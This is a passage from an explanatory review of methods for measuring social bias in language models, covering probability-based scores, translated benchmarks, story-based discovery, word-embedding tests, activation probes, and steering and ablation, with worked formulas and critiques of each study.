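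Two design choices make the second result less impressive. GPT-4 completed both tasks in a single prompt, so its word pairs were already in the text when it generated its decision, which could have made the two more consistent. Bai and colleagues also wrote the decisions to match the word lists. They acknowledge that this may limit how well the result applies to real uses, but they take the result as a sign that tests predict best when they resemble the decision in question.

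### Why two sentences are too few

Other scores use the probabilities that a model assigns to sentences, which can detect a lean too small to change an answer. A common method compares a stereotype, such as "Boys are good at math", with the same sentence about another group. Let x_g be the log-probability of the words "are good at math" after the group g, divided by their number of tokens. The score is:

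$$B_G = x_{\text{boys}} - x_{\text{girls}}$$

A positive value is supposed to mean that the model associates the attribute more strongly with boys. Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Minimal Pair*, show that this conclusion can be wrong. They repeated the comparison with the opposite attribute, "bad at math", in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, meaning the version without alignment training:

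| | "are good at math" | "are bad at math" | Good minus bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Boys** | −3.15 | −3.26 | 0.11 |
| **Girls** | −2.82 | −2.78 | −0.04 |
| **Boys minus girls** | −0.33 | −0.48 | 0.15 |

Both columns probably show that the model finds any statement about mathematical ability more likely after "Girls" than after "Boys". This could happen if people write more often about girls' ability, whether they call it good or bad. Read alone, the first column would suggest that the model associates girls with being good at maths, and the second would suggest the opposite.

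The remedy is to subtract one comparison from the other. If y_g is the score for the opposite attribute, the interaction score is:

$$B_{G\times A} = (x_{\text{boys}} - x_{\text{girls}}) - (y_{\text{boys}} - y_{\text{girls}})$$

In the example it comes to −0.33 + 0.48, or 0.15. Anything that makes both attributes more likely after "Girls" cancels out, leaving a small link between boys and being good at maths. The rows of the table give the same figure, with "good" more likely than "bad" after "Boys" and slightly less likely after "Girls". The 2017 word-embedding association test compared two groups on two sets of attributes, but many later tests based on sentence probabilities dropped the second set.

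Stepanova and colleagues checked how often the problem occurs in BiasShades, an existing collection of stereotypes. They used 158 to 194 stereotypes in each of English, Russian, Spanish and Chinese, and had two language models write paraphrases and opposites. Native speakers accepted more than 90 percent of the samples they checked. In the nine models tested, 17 to 30 percent of stereotypes gave contradictory results like those for maths, where the model preferred the same group for an attribute and its opposite.

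Since opposite signs cancel in an average, the team recommends mutual information for averages over many stereotypes. It measures how much knowing the group tells you about the attribute. They first turn the two scores for each group into a probability of the stereotyped attribute, q_g, and then compare it with the average p over K groups:

$$q_g = \frac{e^{x_g}}{e^{x_g}+e^{y_g}} \qquad\qquad I_{G\times A} = H(p) - \text{average of } H(q_g) \text{ over the groups}$$

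The entropy H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) measures, in bits, the uncertainty about which of the two attributes will follow. The mutual information is therefore the amount by which knowing the group reduces that uncertainty.

For maths, q is about 0.53 for boys and 0.49 for girls, which gives 0.001 bits. The result is small because mutual information grows roughly with the square of the interaction score. Even probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 would give only 0.007 bits. The measure also does not show the direction of the association, so a model that linked girls to mathematical talent just as strongly would get the same value.

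To check that the scores capture associations, the researchers tested them on ordinary objects, where the right answer is known. The models' probabilities matched human judgments well, for example that ovens are hot. To measure reliability, the researchers randomly split the paraphrases of each stereotype into two halves and compared how the halves ranked the stereotypes by strength. The average rank correlation for mutual information was 0.62, ranging from 0.56 in Chinese to 0.68 in English. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard correction for test length, suggests a reliability of about 0.76 for the full set of paraphrases. That is adequate for comparing averages over many stereotypes but rather low for ranking individual ones.

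The team also divided the variance in mutual information among its possible sources, using the 98 stereotypes available in all four languages:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Type of stereotype, such as gender or region | 10.4% |
| Language | 6.1% |
| Model | 4.4% |
| Combinations of these three | 14.5% |
| Residual | 64.6% |

The residual includes differences between individual stereotypes of the same type, such as two stereotypes about women. The choice of model therefore accounts for much less of the variance than the choice of items. Two models' scores are hard to compare if they come from different lists of stereotypes, even lists about the same groups. Testing both models on the same items cancels out much of the variation between items, so a fairly small difference between the models can be detected.

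### When a lower average is not a fairer model

Even on identical items, a lower average need not mean less bias. Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested this for the common practice of translating an English bias test and comparing the averages. The study used 362 items from StereoSet, BBQ and a new set, translated them into seven languages and ran them on ten open models. Each item's score compares the average log-probability per token, ℓ, of a stereotyped and a counter-stereotyped continuation:

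$$SS = \frac{e^{\ell_{\text{stereotyped}}}}{e^{\ell_{\text{stereotyped}}}+e^{\ell_{\text{counter}}}}$$

A score of 0.5 means no preference. The English average was 0.536, and the average was lower than in English in all 70 combinations of model and language, falling to as low as 0.505 in Swahili. Kumar also reworded the English items, mostly by translating them into another language and back, and found that the average typically moved by 0.008 even when the language stayed the same. The drops in Hindi, Korean and Swahili were clearly larger than rewording could explain, but the drop in Spanish was not.

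A fairer model's scores should lie closer to 0.5. The average distance from 0.5 was 0.12 in English and between 0.11 and 0.16 in six of the other languages. In Hindi it was 0.08, but this may not mean the models are fairer in Hindi than in English. Kumar attributes the smaller distance to Hindi's longer continuations, because averaging over more tokens dilutes the effect of the one word that differs.

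The pattern of scores across items changed. The items' English scores correlated at 0.48 with their scores after rewording, but at only 0.23 with their scores after translation. Suppose four items score 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.3 in English, and 0.3, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.7 in translation. The average falls from 0.6 to 0.5, although every preference is as strong as before.

Poor translation explains only part of this. The correlation with English was still only 0.27 among translations that another language model judged fully faithful. Rewording an item within Hindi or Spanish left its score largely unchanged, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.82, so the scores in those languages were not just noise. High correlations were easier to achieve in this test because the rewordings stayed close to the original and kept the contrasting words.

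The models may hold different associations in each language, or translation may change an item's meaning in ways the judge missed. Kumar's data can't separate these explanations. The score also relies on a single pair of continuations, so Stepanova's objection applies to it too. A word might become more likely in translation for reasons unrelated to the group. Differences in length and word frequency accounted for only 5 to 12 percent of the changes, but other differences between the words could matter.

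Kumar also found that coding mistakes can produce believable results. In one public release of StereoSet, the label 0 marks the anti-stereotype, and a programmer who assumes the opposite reverses every item. BBQ lists its options in random order, so treating the first group mentioned as the stereotyped one makes the direction of the measured bias arbitrary. When Kumar put both errors back, the English average fell to 0.49 and none of the differences between languages was reliable. With no warning of an error, a tester would have seen results suggesting that the models were roughly neutral in every language.

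### Inferring a prior from the answers

Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions*, return to the problem that one BBQ score can reflect several kinds of behaviour. They treat a model as if it started with a prior, the Bayesian term for probabilities assigned before seeing the evidence. For BBQ, the prior covers the stereotyped, counter-stereotyped and unknown answers. It summarises the model's behaviour, and Cheng and colleagues do not assume that the model stores it or performs Bayesian reasoning.

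The method starts from the probabilities of the three options on each of m prompts. For prompt i, the observation y_i contains two log-ratios, each comparing a group answer with "unknown":

$$y_i = \left(\log\frac{P_i(S)}{P_i(U)},\ \log\frac{P_i(A)}{P_i(U)}\right)$$

The model of the data is y_i = u + δ_i + noise. Here u is the prior in log-ratio form and is the same for every prompt, while δ_i is the evidence that prompt i provides for each answer. The noise has variance σ². The statistician also assumes in advance that u is probably close to zero, with a precision τ that sets how strong this assumption is. The best estimate minimises:

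$$J(u) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lVert y_i-u-\delta_i\rVert^2+\frac{\tau}{2}\lVert u\rVert^2$$

Cheng and colleagues find the minimum by gradient descent, but an exact solution takes only two lines. At the minimum the gradient is zero:

$$-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(y_i-\hat u-\delta_i)+\tau\hat u=0$$

Multiplying by σ² and collecting the terms in û gives:

$$\hat u=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m}(y_i-\delta_i)}{m+\tau\sigma^2}$$

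The estimate is the sum of the observations, each corrected for the evidence in its prompt, divided by m + τσ². Dividing by m alone would give their average, and the extra term τσ² pulls the result slightly towards zero. To turn û back into probabilities, one exponentiates its two entries, appends a 1 for "unknown", and divides all three by their sum.

To check the correction for evidence, the team generated artificial data from a known prior, with evidence that arbitrarily favoured certain answers. Their estimate came close to the true prior, whereas the evidence skewed a plain average. But the team used their own equations to generate the data and supplied the evidence values, so the check shows that the calculation works, but not that language models behave as the equations assume.

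On BBQ the correction plays no part. Cheng and colleagues used only ambiguous questions and assumed that each provides equal evidence for all three answers, so every δ_i is zero. The estimate then becomes:

$$\hat u=\frac{m}{m+\tau\sigma^2}\,\bar y$$

This is the average log-ratio, shrunk slightly (by 0.4 percent with 1,000 prompts, τ = 1 and σ = 2). The algorithm in the paper adds the full penalty for every batch of prompts, which would shrink the estimate more when batches are small. The estimated prior includes any preference the prompts share, even one caused by their common format.

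Still, the three probabilities are more informative than the BBQ score. The team tested two Gemma 3 models and Llama 3.2 3B on six of BBQ's dimensions. Gemma 3 4B had similar positive scores on disability and religion, but for different reasons. On disability, it gave little probability to "unknown" and much more to both group answers, like the frequent guesser above. On religion, it gave most of the probability to "unknown", but the rest leaned towards the stereotype, like the cautious model. The smaller Gemma 3 1B often gave "unknown" less than half the probability and split the rest fairly evenly between the two group answers. A balanced score can hide this fault. A simple average of each answer's share would also show these differences, without Bayesian statistics.

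Averaging log-ratios can misrepresent a model's typical behaviour. Suppose the stereotyped answer and "unknown" are equally likely on nine prompts, and on a tenth the log-ratio is −20, so "unknown" is practically certain. The average log-ratio is −2, which converts to a probability of 0.12 for the stereotyped answer if we ignore the third option, but the actual average probability is 0.45. Aligned models are often extremely confident, so a few such prompts could dominate the estimate.

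Cheng and colleagues point to the narrow intervals around their estimates as evidence that the data determine the priors well. The variance of each entry of û is:

$$\mathrm{Var}(u\mid y)=\frac{\sigma^2}{m+\tau\sigma^2}$$

The confidence interval for the average log-ratio narrows as the number of prompts grows, even if the prompts differ widely. In the example with 1,000 prompts and σ = 2, suppose the average log-ratio of the stereotyped answer to "unknown" is zero, which corresponds to even odds. The 95 percent interval for those odds runs from 0.88 to 1.13. For individual prompts, the middle 95 percent of odds runs from about 1 to 50 against the stereotyped answer to 50 to 1 in its favour, so the narrow interval for the average doesn't predict how the model will answer the next prompt. The interval also assumes that prompts are independent, but many BBQ questions are variants of the same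 template, so the true uncertainty about the average is probably larger.

### Stereotypes that are not on the list

All these scores measure only stereotypes that someone thought to test. BBQ can't detect a bias that its questions don't cover, and Bai's association test measures only the pairings in its word lists. Adding more prompts about the same stereotypes would make the scores more precise but wouldn't reveal other biases.

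In *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, Pan, Raj and Zhu (2026) try to find the missing associations by having models write stories. They prompt each model for a realistic story of up to ten sentences, naming one or two characters, who differ in gender, race or religion, and one of 87 places, such as a school. With two characters per story, each model writes 8,700 stories about gender and 10,440 each about race and religion. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, then lists each character's traits and splits compound descriptions into simple ones. A separate program merges descriptions with nearly the same meaning.

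The next step looks for traits that are commoner in one group than in another. For a trait Y, a group A and a type of location, the distinctiveness score is:

$$S(Y,A)=\frac{n_A(Y)-\min_i n_{B_i}(Y)}{N_A}$$

Here n_A(Y) is the number of characters from group A with the trait, N_A is the number of characters from that group, and the minimum is the lowest count among the other groups. Pan and colleagues keep a trait if this score is above zero and the groups differ significantly in a chi-squared test (p < 0.05). Finally, they use Qwen3-32B to remove traits that belong to a group by definition, such as "female" for women.

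In two-character stories written by Llama 3.2 3B, Pan and colleagues found 277 associations for women and 167 for men, and between 590 and 684 for each of four racial groups. Some were far from the usual stereotypes, such as Black characters being entrepreneurs and Asian characters being medical professionals. When the prompt asked for stories about conflict and disappointment, the numbers rose to 524 for women and 329 for men, and traits such as "struggles to communicate" became much more common among Asian and Black characters. Such prompts may be rare in ordinary use.

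The totals probably overstate the number of distinct biases. The paper describes a high score as meaning that a trait is more common in one group than in any other, but the formula subtracts the lowest count among the other groups. Suppose "nervous" describes 30 of 100 Asian characters, 40 of 100 Black characters, 35 of 100 Middle Eastern characters and 10 of 100 white characters. The Asian group scores 0.20 even though two groups have higher counts, and the method records "nervous" as an association for three groups. Subtracting the highest count would have left only one association. The significance threshold also allows false positives. If a model treated all groups the same, about 5 percent of the traits, or 500 out of 10,000, would pass the chi-squared test by chance.

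Extracting the traits could also introduce errors. On a sample of 50 stories, the researchers judged that Qwen3-32B found nearly 99 percent of the relevant traits and that 93 percent of those it listed were correct. But the stories it reads include the characters' names or groups, so its own associations could affect how it describes the characters. Replacing the names with neutral labels before this step would show how large that effect is.

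A discovered association also isn't necessarily a social bias in the sense used here, since the task may warrant the difference, and someone has to judge whether it does. Many of the top associations for Buddhists involve meditation or mindfulness, which may be reasonable in a story about a temple and less so in one about a sports ground. The associations that do look like biases need measuring on new stories, because the original stories will tend to exaggerate their size, just as the most striking of twenty prompts exaggerates a model's bias. One way to do this is to search for associations in half of the stories and measure them in the other half.

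## Reading associations from internal activations

Scores based on answers can miss an association that a model encodes but does not express. Researchers with access to the model's activations can look for the association there by measuring the angles between vectors, projecting vectors onto a direction, or training a classifier on them.

### The word-embedding association test

Caliskan and colleagues designed the 2017 word-embedding association test (WEAT) for older systems that store one fixed vector for each word. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. WEAT adapts the Implicit Association Test, as *Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019) explains, but replaces people's reaction times with the similarity between vectors. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

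$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions, regardless of their lengths.

The test needs two sets of target words and two sets of attribute words. In an example from *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018), the targets are words for mathematics (S) and the arts (T), and the attributes are male words (A) and female words (B). The association of a target word c is its average cosine with the male words minus its average cosine with the female words. The effect size d compares the two sets of targets:

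$$g(c)=\underset{a\in A}{\text{mean}}\cos(c,a)-\underset{b\in B}{\text{mean}}\cos(c,b)\qquad\qquad d=\frac{\text{mean}_{S}\,g-\text{mean}_{T}\,g}{\text{standard deviation of } g \text{ over } S\cup T}$$

Real vectors have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose "he" is (1, 0) and "she" is (0, 1):

| Word | Vector | Cosine with "he" | Cosine with "she" | Association |
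|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Calculus** | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| **Algebra** | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| **Poetry** | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| **Sculpture** | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.28 | 0.96 | −0.68 |

The average is 0.44 for mathematics and −0.44 for the arts. Dividing the difference of 0.88 by the standard deviation, 0.58, gives an effect size of 1.52.

Four words are very little evidence, even with an effect size of 1.52. WEAT checks significance with a permutation test, which reassigns the target words to the two sets in every possible way. Here there are six ways, and only the real assignment gives a difference as large as 0.88, so the p-value is 1/6, or 0.17. The effect size is also a poor measure of the absolute strength of an association. If all four associations were a hundred times weaker, the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor and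 the effect size would still be 1.52.

*Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) points out that WEAT can confirm that a stereotype exists but cannot prove that none does. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

In a language model, a word's vector depends on the layer and on the surrounding text. *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* (2024) passes each word through the model BERT without surrounding text, runs WEAT at every layer and averages the results. SEAT, a variant of WEAT, uses whole sentences and can compare, for example, how close sentences about a group are to "This person is trustworthy" and to "This person is unreliable".

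*Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) adapts SEAT to check whether further training makes a model more biased. Such training distorts the whole space of activations, so cosines from before and after are hard to compare. The researchers therefore described each sentence by its similarity to 1,000 fixed reference sentences and measured distances between these descriptions. They made more and less harmful versions of three small models. In 15 of 18 settings, how far groups moved towards the negative sentences correlated with the increase in biased output. The method can flag a version that has become more biased, but it doesn't identify the groups affected, and part of the shift may come from a change in how readily the model refuses.

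### The direction method

WEAT compares each word with a list of examples. The direction method first condenses the examples into a single vector that stands for a contrast, such as female versus male. The researcher collects two contrasting sets of texts, D_A and D_B, and records the activation h of each text at one layer, usually at the last token. Subtracting one average from the other gives the direction u, and dividing u by its length gives a unit vector v. The score of any new text x is its projection onto v:

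$$u=\underset{x\in D_A}{\text{mean}}\,h_x-\underset{x\in D_B}{\text{mean}}\,h_x\qquad\qquad v=\frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert}\qquad\qquad \text{score}(x)=v\cdot h_x$$

Suppose two texts about women have the activations (4, 5) and (6, 7), and two about men have (1, 1) and (3, 3). The averages are (5, 6) and (2, 2), so the difference is (3, 4). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives the unit vector (0.6, 0.8). If a sentence about a nurse of unstated gender has the activation (4, 4.5), its score is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 4.5, or 6.0.

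We can interpret this score only by comparing it with others. The average text about women scores 7.8 and the average text about men scores 2.8, so the midpoint is 5.3 and the nurse sentence lies slightly on the female side. Using zero as the neutral point would misclassify the average text about men as female.

The same problem occurs in real models. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, built a gender direction from sentences describing people and applied it to a task where the model fills in a missing pronoun. In the small model Qwen 1.8B, the scores correlated at 0.82 with the model's pronoun preferences, but most were above zero, including many for sentences where the model preferred "he". The team corrected this by subtracting the average activation of a sample of the new sentences. This works only if the sample is balanced. If the sentences were all about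 nurses, subtracting the average would remove the bias the researcher wanted to measure.

The scores closely tracked the outputs of eight models on the kind of sentences used to build the direction. The correlation ranged from 0.69 to 0.96 when the direction was a simple difference of averages, and from 0.85 to 0.98 when Cyberey and colleagues gave more weight to texts that produced a stronger gender prediction. But the outputs were the models' answers when asked which gender a sentence described, and many of the sentences contained explicitly gendered words, so part of the correlation reflects models correctly identifying a stated gender rather than stereotyping. Cyberey and colleagues note that what they call gender bias may or may not cause harm.

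The contrast can also be based on a trait instead of a group. In *Profiling Bias in LLMs*, Schuster, Dinisor and colleagues (2024) built directions for warmth and competence, two dimensions that psychologists use to describe stereotypes, and projected 100 common female names and 100 common male names onto them. All twelve models they tested, most of them small, showed significant differences between the female and male names. Female names generally scored higher on warmth and male names on competence.

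The team tested the directions by using them to classify words that were not used to build them. Accuracy on warmth ranged from 66 to 83 percent. On competence, accuracy for the small model GPT-Neo was only 33 percent with a cut-off of zero, but 71 percent with the average score as the cut-off.

Another way to find a direction is to compare matched phrases. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) subtracts the activation for "She is" from the one for "He is", does the same for other pairs, and uses principal component analysis to find the main axis of the differences. With either method, a single direction may miss much of the relevant information. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that gender information is spread over hundreds of directions, so a neutral score on one doesn't show that a text carries no gender information.

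### Probes that read refused comparisons

A linear probe also uses a direction, but this one is learned from labelled examples to separate them as well as possible. The probe multiplies the activation by a vector of weights, adds a constant and converts the result into a probability.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Llamas Really Think?*, used probes on questions that models decline to answer, such as which of two ethnic groups is more positive. A model computes activations for the words in the question before it writes anything, so a probe can read them even if the answer is a refusal. Their probe follows the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. It gives each word a score θ·h, and the difference between two scores determines the probability that word α ranks above word β:

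$$P(\alpha \text{ above } \beta)=\frac{e^{\theta\cdot h_\alpha}}{e^{\theta\cdot h_\alpha}+e^{\theta\cdot h_\beta}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta\cdot(h_\alpha-h_\beta)}}$$

With scores of 1.2 and 0.5, for example, the probability is 0.67.

Tang and colleagues learned the weights θ from harmless pairs: moral and immoral actions, positive and negative emotions, and larger and smaller numbers. They trained the probe on the model's own answers about these pairs when those answers were coherent, and on human labels otherwise. They applied the same weights to pairs of countries, religions, ideologies and job titles. A group's win rate is the share of its pairs in which it ranks higher, so 50 percent means no lean for or against the group.

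European countries had the higher win rate against African ones in ten of the 13 models, including Mistral 7B, where it was 65.6 percent. Left-wing ideologies had the higher win rate against right-wing ones in 12 of the 13. The exception was a version of GPT-J with extra training on posts from a far-right message board. That training lowered the left's win rate from 71.3 to 44.7 percent. This change in the expected direction is good evidence that the probe detects something real. The probe also made 27 percent fewer errors than WEAT on harmless test pairs.

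The win rate measures how consistently one group ranks higher, but not by how much, since a probability of 0.51 counts the same as one of 0.99. The significance test also treats every pair as independent. The roughly 2,500 pairs come from only about 100 countries, 50 on each side, so the results are less certain than the number of pairs suggests. The evidence also doesn't establish a preference. The activations for European countries resemble those for happy emotions or moral actions more closely than the activations for African countries do, but this could simply be because the training text contains more news about war and poverty in Africa.

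### What a name or a job reveals about the user

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, examined what models encode about their users. They wrote 2,500 synthetic dialogues in which users state their gender (male or female), race (Black or white) and class (rich or poor). Each dialogue also mentions someone with different attributes, such as a poor user's rich neighbour, so that the probes learn to distinguish the user from other people. They trained one probe per attribute at every layer of four open models, with 1 to 24 billion parameters, and kept the best layer.

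They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. On dialogues like those in the training set, the AUC was above 0.98 for the three larger models and above 0.92 for the smallest.

The gender probes were trained on users who stated their gender outright, but they also responded to indirect cues. When users gave only a first name, the probe for Magistral, a French model, separated typically male from typically female names with an AUC of 0.989. When users mentioned only their job, the gender readings in the three larger models correlated at 0.79 to 0.87 with the actual share of women in each occupation. Class readings followed wages less closely, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.70. The gender results suggest that "I am a nurse" moves the activations in the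 same direction as "I am a woman".

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also compared the readings with a survey in which Americans rated the associations of foods, sports, clothes and other items. The agreement was uneven. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, ordered 92.3 percent of pairs of foods by gender as people did, but only 51.2 percent of pairs of clothes by class, about as good as guessing. The training text of the smallest model, OLMo 2 1B, is public, so they could compare its gender readings for occupations with the gender of the people the text describes in those jobs. The correlation was 0.80.

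In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) studied 470 first names in four open models. They built a gender direction from nine pairs of words such as "she" and "he", averaging each word's activations over 6,000 sentences. They checked the direction by using projections onto it to predict whether a name usually belongs to a woman or a man. In Llama 3.1 8B, these predictions were 75.2 percent accurate, compared with 75.5 percent using the full activations and 47.1 percent using projections onto a random direction.

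The projections also correlated at 0.65 with the actual share of women among people with each name. But when An and colleagues asked the model whether a name was male or female, the probability it gave to "female" correlated at 0.87 with that share, so reading the activations is not always more accurate than asking. The same name scored as more female after a sentence stating that the person was a nurse, and unisex names shifted the most.

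An and colleagues then tested whether these projections explain biased decisions. They put each name into biographies from 28 occupations and had the models identify the person's job. For each occupation, they calculated a bias coefficient, the correlation between how female a name is and how often the model identified the job correctly. They also calculated an internal coefficient, the correlation between the name's projection and the probability of the correct job. Across occupations, the two coefficients correlated at 0.61 in Llama and 0.76 in Mistral.

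For individual jobs, the internal coefficient was often misleading. In Llama, the bias coefficient for nurses was 0.66, meaning that the model tended to recognise nurses more successfully the more female their names were, but the internal coefficient was only 0.12. For accountants, the bias coefficient was only −0.10 but the internal one was −0.42, so an auditor relying on the projections would have worried about accountants instead of nurses.

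### Comparing concepts without a test set

The methods above need lists of names, jobs or word pairs for each bias. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (Gao, Wan and colleagues, 2025) introduced BiasLens to avoid this. To test whether "doctor" is closer to "male" or "female", BiasLens has GPT-4o write sentences about doctors, then trains a probe at each layer of the model being tested to distinguish these sentences from random web text. It then runs that model on a neutral sentence, such as "This is a description of the person", and pushes the activations along the probe's direction until the probe assigns a 99.9 percent probability that they concern a doctor.

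A sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as a long list of mostly inactive features, converts the final activations from before and after this change. The difference between the two normalised lists is the concept vector C for "doctor". After repeating the process for "male" and "female", the method calculates:

$$S=\left|\cos(C_{\text{doctor}},C_{\text{male}})-\cos(C_{\text{doctor}},C_{\text{female}})\right|$$

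If the two cosines are 0.5 and 0.4, the score is 0.1 whichever group has the higher cosine, so the score doesn't show which group the model associates more closely with doctors. In one medical example, Gao and colleagues report a score of 0.11 for surgery and the contrast between public and private insurance, but only the two separate cosines show which kind of insurance is closer to surgery.

The abstract reports a correlation above 0.85 with traditional bias measures, but in the full results for three models, correlations with four output-based measures range from −0.94 to 1.00. Each correlation is calculated from only six concepts, so swapping two neighbours in a perfect ranking lowers it to 0.94. These comparisons also use topics such as food and service in reviews, and positive and negative sentiment instead of social groups. For gender and occupation, the correlations range from 0.42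 to 0.79 with SEAT and from 0.15 to 0.49 with a measure based on sentence probabilities.

Even without a test set, the score still depends on the examples used to train the probe. If GPT-4o uses "he" more often in its sentences about doctors, the probe may learn a direction that partly encodes male gender, and the score would then reflect GPT-4o's association as well as the tested model's.

### Controls

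Measuring activations along a direction always produces a number, even if the direction means nothing, so the measurement needs a baseline. The simplest baseline is a set of random directions. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) uses 20 random vectors at every layer. In An's study, the gender direction was 75 percent accurate, which was more accurate than the random direction.

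Random directions can be too weak a control. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a fixed vector and a random one has a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. Real activations are far from random, and even unrelated concepts can have much larger cosines because they share features such as grammar or word frequency. A stricter control repeats the whole procedure with concepts unrelated to the group. A BiasLens score of 0.1 for insurance would be little evidence of bias if surgery and the contrast between Tuesday and Wednesday also scored 0.1. This control is especially important for BiasLens because its score is an absolute difference, which can't be negative, so noise alone pushes the average above zero.

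The third control is to test on new text, preferably of a different kind. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations* builds the direction from all but one dataset and tests it on the one left out. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) trained probes on introductions in which users stated their age, gender, race or class. The probes reached 100 percent accuracy in cross-validation, but after six more rounds of neutral conversation, accuracy on age had fallen to 67 percent in OLMo 2 7B. The model still gave the correct age group the highest probability in about 90 percent of cases, so it had apparently kept the information. The probe had probably learned features of the introductions that did not carry over to the later conversation.

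### Information that the model does not use

An association found in a model's activations may have no effect on its output, even if the reading passes every control. In the two-dimensional example above, the gender direction was (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the model's next step calculates an applicant's rating as 0.8 times the first number in the activation minus 0.6 times the second. The average text about women, (5, 6), gets 4.0 − 3.6, or 0.4. The average text about men, (2, 2), gets 1.6 − 1.2, which is also 0.4. A probe could easily read gender from these activations, but moving along the gender direction doesn't change the rating, because the rating depends only on the direction (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to it.

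Later layers of a real model are more complicated, but the same thing can happen there. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) found that a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B survived alignment training but no longer drove the generated text.

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) came closer to showing that models use the associations they encode by measuring activations and behaviour in the same conversations. They wrote 50 pairs of conversations for each of nine groups, one with cues such as a Kwanzaa celebration and one without, and ended each conversation with a request for five films. When the cues suggested an Asian user, the size of the change in Llama 3 8B's activations correlated at 0.87 with the size of the change in its recommendations. Cues suggesting a white user did not significantly change any model's recommendations,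 and the correlation for those cues never exceeded 0.34. However, the cues may have changed the activations and the recommendations separately, and only an intervention such as steering or ablation can settle whether they did.

### Knowing a user's group is not yet a bias

If a probe can predict a user's gender from the name "Emily", the model has encoded knowledge about names, most of it accurate. Whether this amounts to a social bias depends on how the model uses that knowledge. Neplenbroek and colleagues note that adapting to a user's culture can make answers more satisfying, but they also cite evidence that some models give longer and more detailed answers to users they infer are men. A user's gender doesn't justify that difference when the question is about mortgage rates.

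The inference can also be a stereotype itself. When a user said he was a man and later discussed clothing design, Gemma 2 9B came to represent him as a woman. All three models that Neplenbroek and colleagues tested made this kind of error about gender. The error is an encoded bias even if no answer changes, because a stereotype has overridden what the user said.

A cue may also signal more than the intended group. A first name can suggest age and class as well as gender, and a dialect can suggest a region. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that different cues for the same group changed models' behaviour in different ways. Researchers should therefore not assume that a probe's response to one kind of cue shows how the model treats the whole group.

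### Only open models can be read

All these methods need the model's activations, which anyone can record from an open-weight model but outsiders can't see in the leading closed ones. Most of the models in these studies have fewer than 25 billion parameters, and the largest, a version of Llama 2 in Tang's study, has 70 billion. In *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025) give the lack of access to activations as a reason for inferring associations from outputs instead.

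Bouchaud and Ramaciotti faced the same limit with GPT-5. The model declined over 98 percent of requests for career advice that began with the user's gender. But when its stored notes about a user mentioned a sport associated with men, it recommended the more stereotypically male of two jobs 82.7 percent of the time. They conclude that GPT-5 encodes the user's gender and acts on it. That is plausible given what they found in open models, but they saw only GPT-5's answers, which could also come from a direct association between certain sports and certain jobs. OpenAI could check by running the same probes on GPT-5.

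## Testing whether an encoded association can change a decision

Researchers test whether a model uses an association found in its activations by altering those activations while the model runs and checking whether its output changes. In two studies from 2026, these alterations changed many hiring and mortgage decisions in models that treated matched applicants almost equally. But the researchers altered the activations far more than changing an applicant's name would, so the results do not show whether the associations affect decisions in ordinary use.

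### Steering and ablation

Steering adds a direction to an activation h. If u is the difference between two groups' average activations and α is a strength that the researcher chooses, the new activation is:

$$h' = h + \alpha u$$

Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction. If v is the direction scaled to a length of 1, then:

$$h' = h - (v\cdot h)\,v$$

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the average text about women was (5, 6) and the average text about men was (2, 2), so u is (3, 4) and v is (0.6, 0.8). Steering the average text about men with α = 1 gives (5, 6), the average for women. With α = 10 it gives (32, 42), which is unlike any real text. Ablation turns both averages into (0.32, −0.24), so later layers can no longer use this direction to tell the groups apart.

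That point is also a long way from either group. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that plain ablation of race and gender directions left Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. They used affine editing instead, which moves the score along v to a neutral value m rather than to zero:

$$h' = h - (v\cdot h - m)\,v$$

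With m at the midpoint of 5.3, both averages in the example become (3.5, 4), halfway between the groups.

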